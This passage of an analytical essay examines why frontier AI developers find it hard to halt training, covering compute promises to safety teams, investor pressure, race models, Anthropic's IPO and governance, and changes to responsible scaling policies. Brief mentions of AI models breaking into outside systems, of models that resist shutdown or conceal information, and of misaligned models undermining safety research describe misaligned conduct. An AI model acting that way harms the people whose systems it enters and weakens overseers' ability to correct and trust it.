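Some expansion, however, starts at the top. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where OpenAI employees worked out how to build products that Altman had announced on social media. Two unnamed people told the reporter about it. The same article covers OpenAI's decision in early 2026 to cut "side quests", including its video generator Sora, and concentrate on products such as coding tools for businesses. In December, Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, relayed a Bloomberg report that executives had told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star". Senior managers can evidently end a project within months. Expansion therefore doesn't require a decision by any single team, but someone has the authority to refuse it, and a stopping rule has to bind whoever allocates the chips.

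### Rival teams at Google and Meta

Google had two leading AI groups for nine years. It started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing unnamed sources, that DeepMind's leaders had sought more independence from Google for years without getting it. Published work shows that both groups were building large language models. DeepMind described Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in December 2021. Four months later, Google's own researchers described PaLM, which has 540 billion.

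In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining their talent, backed by Google's computing resources, would significantly accelerate progress. A year later he moved the remaining model-building teams and the responsible AI teams from Google Research there. Two groups that each want their own large model will ask for more chips than one group would, but they also waste chips on overlapping work. Ending the rivalry was a way to speed up because a merged group can put all its chips into a single larger run.

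Meta has reorganised more often. In 2023 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said that researchers behind Llama, Meta's main language model, had fought over computing power with another Meta team building a competing model. In June 2025 Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. That October it cut about 600 jobs in the division, from its long-standing research laboratory and its product and infrastructure teams, but spared the small group building the next frontier model.

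The New York Times reported in December 2025, again citing unnamed employees, that Wang had clashed with two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth. Cox and Bosworth wanted the new model to improve Meta's advertising and social media feeds, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. If the report is right, both sides wanted a more capable model but disagreed about what it was for.

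### The 20 per cent promise

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It disbanded the team in May 2024, within days of announcing Sutskever's departure and of Leike's resignation, and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

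Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six unnamed sources familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said its quarterly compute budget was much smaller, and that managers routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity available between budget meetings. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

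Five sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. Former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company, which helps explain why the sources were anonymous, though Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause.

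One of the sources told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, a twentieth each year, or almost nothing until the fourth. Under each reading, the promise covered only a share of the 2023 compute, which OpenAI was about to outgrow. OpenAI told investors that its capacity had tripled in 2025, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. If capacity tripled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team a fifth of its 2023 compute each year, yet the team's share of the company's total would have fallen from 20 per cent to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three.

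OpenAI has since given the promise a broader meaning. In a July 2024 letter to US senators, it said the commitment covered safety work across the whole company and that it was upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI introduced the 20 per cent and the new team in the same sentence, and it has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept the promise under either reading.

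### Launch dates and departures

Product teams want to release a finished model while safety teams still need time to test it. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

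Testimony under oath is stronger evidence. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, she said that Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the model had been evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the body meant to make such decisions. Campbell also said that the company had been research-focused when she arrived and had become more like a product organisation. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, because, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she saw no opening elsewhere in the company for the work she wanted to do. Musk was trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so his side had reason to call critical witnesses.

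Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight other researchers had left by August 2024, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that the number of people working on the safety of future, more capable systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is a former employee's estimate, and people leave for many reasons, including very large offers from rivals. Still, the departures removed the people most likely to argue for a halt inside the company.

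A developer that dissolves its separate safety team isn't necessarily retreating from safety. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, accepts that critics had good reason for scepticism but questions the value of isolating safety researchers. Researchers who work beside the engineers training a model will hear about problems sooner. But they usually report to a manager who has promised to deliver that model, and they no longer have their own budget that an outsider could look up. The arrangement could work if the safety researchers kept a guaranteed share of compute and could take a disagreement to someone above that manager.

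### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for persisting with a failing course because of what one has already put into it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They all then read invented results showing that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and read that it had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. Each of the other three groups gave the chosen division less than $10 million on average.

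Later studies mostly support the effect. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of research and found that people responsible for the first decision tend to commit more. But in *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of it among 365 people making advertising and product-design decisions. Putting more money into a troubled division can also be sensible, and Staw's students had no way to know whether it was. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had changed.

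Staw's effect appeared after failure, so it doesn't explain capability scaling as a whole, which has mostly succeeded on its own terms, with better models and rising revenue. Nor is it a bias to take account of a signed contract for chips, because the developer must still pay during a halt. The research fits the narrower case of an executive who has approved a training run, after which the model does badly in safety tests. That executive probably shouldn't judge alone whether to continue. Setting a threshold beforehand should help. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people committed less to a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course.

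### Anthropic moves staff the other way

Mathur reports that in late 2026 Anthropic transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Capability teams have the most to lose from a halt, so these changes are evidence that they do not always get their way.

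Anthropic's decision to delay the training run on its own also went further than one critic had expected. A month earlier, in October, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document the company published before selling shares. He concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and he took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement. He still had doubts after the delay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice.

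The size of the move is hard to judge because Anthropic has not said how many people remain on capability work. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, which implies a workforce of roughly 5,000 or more. A hundred people would then be at most about 2 per cent of the company, though a larger share of its technical staff. The transfer also disrupted capability work less than it normally would, since a pretraining team has less to do while its main run is on hold. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic may postpone the run again if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

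The first real test of the transfers will come when that run begins. If the staff go back to pretraining, Anthropic will have moved them to safety only while there was less pretraining to do. Hiring can also offset transfers. If Larkfield moves 100 people from capability research to safety and hires 100 replacements, its safety team grows but its capability work does not shrink. To detect this, an outsider would need quarterly counts of how many people do each kind of work, based on what they actually do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track researchers' time, among other measures.

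Compute would be a stronger test, because safety researchers can do little without chips, as Leike's team found. As a baseline, Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the share is still near 6 per cent in mid-2027, the staff moves will have changed less than they seem to. A higher figure would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic had checked how it classified the work. Part of the new effort goes into improving reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned, and the same improvements could easily make them more capable.

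### When agents do the research

Until recently a developer needed hundreds of skilled, willing people to expand. That gave employees some power, since losing enough of them would slow the company down whatever its chief executive wanted. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make developers less dependent on staff. According to prospectus figures reported in Mint, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Volume of code is a poor measure of research progress, and these are the company's own figures in a document meant to attract investors, but the trend is clear. In one scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as The Decoder summarises it, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or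 more.

Suppose Larkfield moves half of its 200 capability researchers to safety, and over the following year better agents double the output of each researcher who remains, returning capability research to its original level. Gan's equation for capability growth has no term for staff, so in that model moving researchers doesn't slow capability growth unless chips move with them.

Safety teams can use agents too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on the task in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents had a score to improve, which much safety work lacks. Even so, the agents cost about $22 an hour, so a safety team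 with enough compute could get far more done than its members could alone.

For now, reviewers can still delay work on a dangerous model by refusing to approve it. Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and AI-driven research used only about 12 per cent of its research compute in the same July week. If agents take over reviewing, a resignation like Leike's will set a developer back much less, and staff who want a halt will have to win the argument over how the developer allocates its chips.

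## How investors and rivals raise the cost of stopping

Staff who want a halt also face pressure from investors and rivals. Investors paid for the chips because they expect a return, and rivals will sell to any customer a slower developer disappoints. A developer with patient investors and no rivals would still sometimes continue when the public would want it to stop, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

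### The developer's sum and the public's

Suppose that training Heron 5 would earn Larkfield $20 billion and add a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster costing society $100 trillion. Larkfield is worth $1 trillion, and it cannot lose more than that. (These are invented figures.)

| | Larkfield | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at 0.5 per cent | $5 billion | $500 billion |
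| Chance of disaster at which a $20 billion gain breaks even | 2 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

Larkfield expects a net gain of $15 billion, so it continues. Society would have a net gain only if Heron 5 brought everyone else at least $480 billion in benefits. A very useful model might do that, but Larkfield has no need to check. Better risk estimates would not resolve the conflict, because Larkfield and the public can agree that the risk is 0.5 per cent and still disagree about whether Larkfield should continue.

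Governments usually deal with such gaps by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but no court can collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance could work in principle. A fair premium for Heron 5 would be about $500 billion, and at that price Larkfield would stop. But nobody sells such a policy. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

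A prospectus covers only the first column of the table because it is written for people who might buy shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out how little Anthropic wrote about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

Developers often reply that a rival would take the same step anyway. If q is the chance that Corvane trains an equally dangerous model when Larkfield halts, the halt avoids (1 − q) × $500 billion of expected harm. If q is 90 per cent, that is $50 billion, still more than the $20 billion Larkfield gives up. On these figures, the reply justifies continuing only if q is above 96 per cent. It also depends on the danger arising only once, from whoever takes the step first. If each company's model adds its own danger, Larkfield's halt avoids the full $500 billion whatever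 Corvane does.

### Two models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and no later AI matters. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival, which ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

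Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing is

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4 and its AI causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. A lead of 0.5 would make the AI completely safe. At maximum enmity, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster works out at two in three for two teams and five in six for five teams, because leads shrink as more teams enter.

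The teams in the model lose everything in a disaster, unlike Larkfield, and they still cut safety. Making developers liable for all the harm they cause would therefore correct Larkfield's calculation but would not end the race. The model also includes the respectable argument that a leader can use its lead to make its work safer, though only one team can have the lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, the race between two firms continues instead of ending with one winner. A firm that breaks a shared slowdown gains only until its rival notices and speeds up too, so both firms may prefer to maintain the slowdown.

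The two models reach different conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and his colleagues found that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting safety could put it ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more tempted to break a slowdown when progress is hidden. Both can be right, because openness helps firms that will keep responding to each other for years but can hurt when each has one last decision to make.

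A promise to slow down together is therefore harder to keep if developers believe the race has a finish line. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If the other developers think the same about themselves, the 2013 model describes them better than the 2026 one. The wording that Nolan quotes is more guarded. In it, Anthropic describes AI-driven research as already happening and as a hazard, because its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" and misaligned ones could undermine that work. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

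### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the fullest public account of what a frontier developer owes. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, lists the company's largest contracts for computing power: $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for many of these contracts whether or not it uses the capacity.

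Estimates of the total vary with what people count. The same column puts it at roughly $500 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that by the time of the listing Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year, which would not quite cover those payments, even before salaries.

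A short training halt costs less than these sums suggest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Over six weeks that is some $4.3 billion, but during a halt Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers, who have been asking for more than it can supply. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which brought in about $105 billion more. The two sums together would cover the coming year's commitments three times over.

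A halt would cost Anthropic more later, if a rival releases something better. Many of its customers can leave at any time, and the five biggest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue grew by about half in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing and links it partly to OpenAI's impressive new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also cut prices on its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). After a halt of two or three years, Anthropic could have far fewer customers and still owe most of the remaining $830 billion.

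Investors can put a price on a six-week delay, but a sound stopping rule is harder to price because it halts work until someone shows that it is safe to continue, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Before signing for new data centres, Larkfield could reduce the cost of stopping by negotiating the right to postpone or resell capacity if its stopping rule takes effect.

### The listing

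Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion of this went to the company before fees and the rest to existing shareholders.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took the rest. Their shares carry no votes, but several of the seven sell Anthropic chips or cloud services. These suppliers would gain from Anthropic's expansion, and lose from a long halt, both as shareholders and as sellers. Google also competes with Anthropic, but it owned 13.7 per cent of the company after the listing. Because it shares in Anthropic's success, its enmity, in the terms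 of the 2013 model, should be a little lower.

AI companies also compete to raise money. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. After Anthropic's successful debut, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* described growing pressure on OpenAI to move quickly. OpenAI also has large spending plans to fund. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and CNBC reported the following February that the company had told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

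### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Public shareholders can't vote Amodei out for stopping. A company run by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them control the outcome. Their control ends about three years after the number of founders remaining falls below three. The draft prospectus warned buyers that this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who dislike the management can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. The Los Angeles Times column's conclusion that they can do nothing is therefore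 right only about voting.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the first board majority appointed by the Trust to April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined.

The Trust is the part of Anthropic most likely to stop a training run that the founders wanted, but it could do so only indirectly. If Amodei refused to halt, the trustees would have to replace directors until a majority favoured a halt, and the new board would then have to instruct him to stop or dismiss him. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The prospectus's cover page is consistent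 with this reading. It describes a special class of employee shares with votes on "certain limited matters", but does not list those matters.

Investors could also get around the Trust, at least before the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of them terminate the arrangement. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had included such provisions in case the experiment went wrong. This is a reasonable precaution with an untested institution, but investors may most want to use it when the trustees are doing their job.

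*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from before the filing, warns more generally that the Trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and that events at OpenAI showed real power in an AI company may not match its documents.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who ran it. The company had told them in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

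After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman got his job back five days after he was dismissed, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

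A law firm that reviewed the episode found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so this was not a failed attempt to stop AI development. The directors also explained their decision badly, which made it easier for employees to side with Altman. Still, they had the legal power to make the decision and could not make it last, because staff could leave and a wealthy partner was ready to hire them. A board that ordered a halt might face the same threat. If Mowshowitz is right about the employees' votes at Anthropic, staff there would also have a formal way to resist the trustees.

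OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after agreeing terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model even if the company's own policy would allow its release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

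On paper this is stronger than anything in Anthropic's filing, because it gives a named body the power to hold back a particular model. But the power explicitly covers release, and a company can obey a release hold while it keeps training. The foundation's independence is also limited, because most of its directors sit on the company's board. A critic quoted in Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement should its structure make it harder to get a good price for its shares.

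### What public benefit directors may and must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each interest gets.

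If Larkfield were a public benefit corporation, its directors could lawfully refuse to train Heron 5 and give up the $20 billion. The law would require them to consider the $500 billion of expected harm to others, but they could still lawfully train Heron 5, provided they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgement might make.

Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a listed company, the minimum is 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. A member of the public who would suffer in a disaster cannot use this duty to demand a halt.

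The legal form of a public benefit corporation matters less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company's business decisions either. An ordinary board could defend a six-month halt as protecting the company's long-term value. But if a halt will clearly and permanently cost shareholders money, directors of a public benefit corporation can admit this and go ahead, whereas an ordinary board would have to find a financial reason.

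### When investors want caution

Investors also have reasons to want safety, because a serious accident can bring lawsuits, frighten customers and invite regulation. After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, an analyst told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the immediate question was how misbehaving models would affect the companies' ability to grow. By then, Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear but that "the market will reward it", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

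These reasons are strongest for accidents that a company could survive. If a disaster costs H and a company is worth V, the company can lose at most the smaller of H and V. Larkfield would pay the full cost of a $50 billion accident, assuming the courts made it, so its shareholders should want precautions against one. It would pay only 1 per cent of the cost of the $100 trillion disaster. Investors can therefore push a developer to prevent embarrassing break-ins while leaving it with little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

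Investors who own a slice of the whole economy have more reason to want Larkfield to stop. Suppose a pension fund holds 1 per cent of Larkfield and 1 per cent of every other company, and half of the $100 trillion loss would fall on those other companies. The fund's share of Larkfield's gain is $200 million, but its expected loss on its other holdings is $2.5 billion, so it should want Larkfield to stop. Real funds seldom act this way, because each is a small shareholder and its managers worry about falling behind other managers this year. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 per cent would also protect them from pressure by such a fund, as it does from impatient shareholders.

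On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the Monday when he announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run. The rise added close to $200 billion to the company's market value, so the announcement did not drive investors away.

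It is much harder to say that the delay caused the rise. Economists normally estimate how a share moves with the wider market, using months of past prices, and then look for a return on the day of the news beyond what the market explains:

unexplained return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and α and β are estimated from the earlier prices. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a month, too short a time to estimate α or β with confidence. They had also moved nearly as much without such news. They fell about 13 per cent from open to close on their first day, and by the Friday before the announcement they had dropped to $91.88, so part of Monday's rise may have been a recovery.

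In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called for laws that would bind every developer, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of slower rivals. He also gave a provisional date for resuming. A rise in the share price under those conditions is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt with no end date.

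## What developers' own rules require

Amodei said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that no safety incident prompted the delay to Anthropic's next training run, and nothing in the company's published safety framework required it.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, these three companies, Meta, xAI and eleven others signed voluntary commitments. They promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments let each company set its own thresholds and judge its own safeguards.

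The table applies the five questions to each framework. The Meta and xAI rows describe texts from 2025, which either company may have revised since. The OpenAI row describes the April 2025 version, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | Activity halted | Who decides | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI doubles the pace of AI progress or could replace the research staff, and rivals' positions meet set conditions | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead | Published review, compulsory for some reports |
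| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research | Release at High, further development at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by senior staff | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | A "critical capability level" | Release, and for some risks large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies | A safety case that those bodies accept | "Where required or appropriate" |
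| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development | Senior managers | Safeguards that bring the risk down | At Meta's discretion |
| xAI (August 2025) | Poor scores on tests of refusal and honesty, or an imminent threat | Deployment, with a shutdown as an option | xAI staff | Better scores, and nothing definite after a shutdown | Limited, at xAI's discretion |

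OpenAI's and Meta's current rules contain the clearest instructions to stop development, but these apply only at a very high level of danger. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework contained a clearer instruction.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic defined ascending AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards, and matched them to capability thresholds. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would take interim measures, and if those failed, it would withdraw or delete the model. It also promised to pause the training of any equally capable or stronger model until the required security was in place.

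Anthropic's criterion was fixed, but the company could change the details. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasonably explained that the standard was meant for a danger that came mainly from large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal a model. But it changed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

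Anthropic's old policy also had escape clauses. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. From October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### The conditions that replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the earlier promise with an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The current version of the policy (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations.

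One case is when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The other case is when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

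Suppose Larkfield adopts the same commitments. Its model, Heron 4, is highly capable, but so is the latest model from Corvane, a rival with poor safeguards. Because of Corvane alone, Larkfield isn't ahead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither duty to delay applies, however dangerous Heron 4 is. If Corvane has adopted the same commitments, it has no duty to delay either.

Uncertainty has the same effect. Larkfield would need clear evidence of what Corvane will soon build, or strong evidence of how well Corvane protects the models it keeps secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

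Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company without a framework already is.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky (2026) defends the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do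 so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but many people had understood the policy as a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, recalls Anthropic employees saying in almost every conversation on the subject that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on those promises.

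The timing strengthens the critics' case. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing alone while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The old escape clause already covered much of that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the clause if necessary. It would have had to explain publicly, at a tense moment, which rival's conduct justified the exception. Changing the rule early was more orderly, but it also removed the duty to pause when no rival's conduct would have justified an exception.

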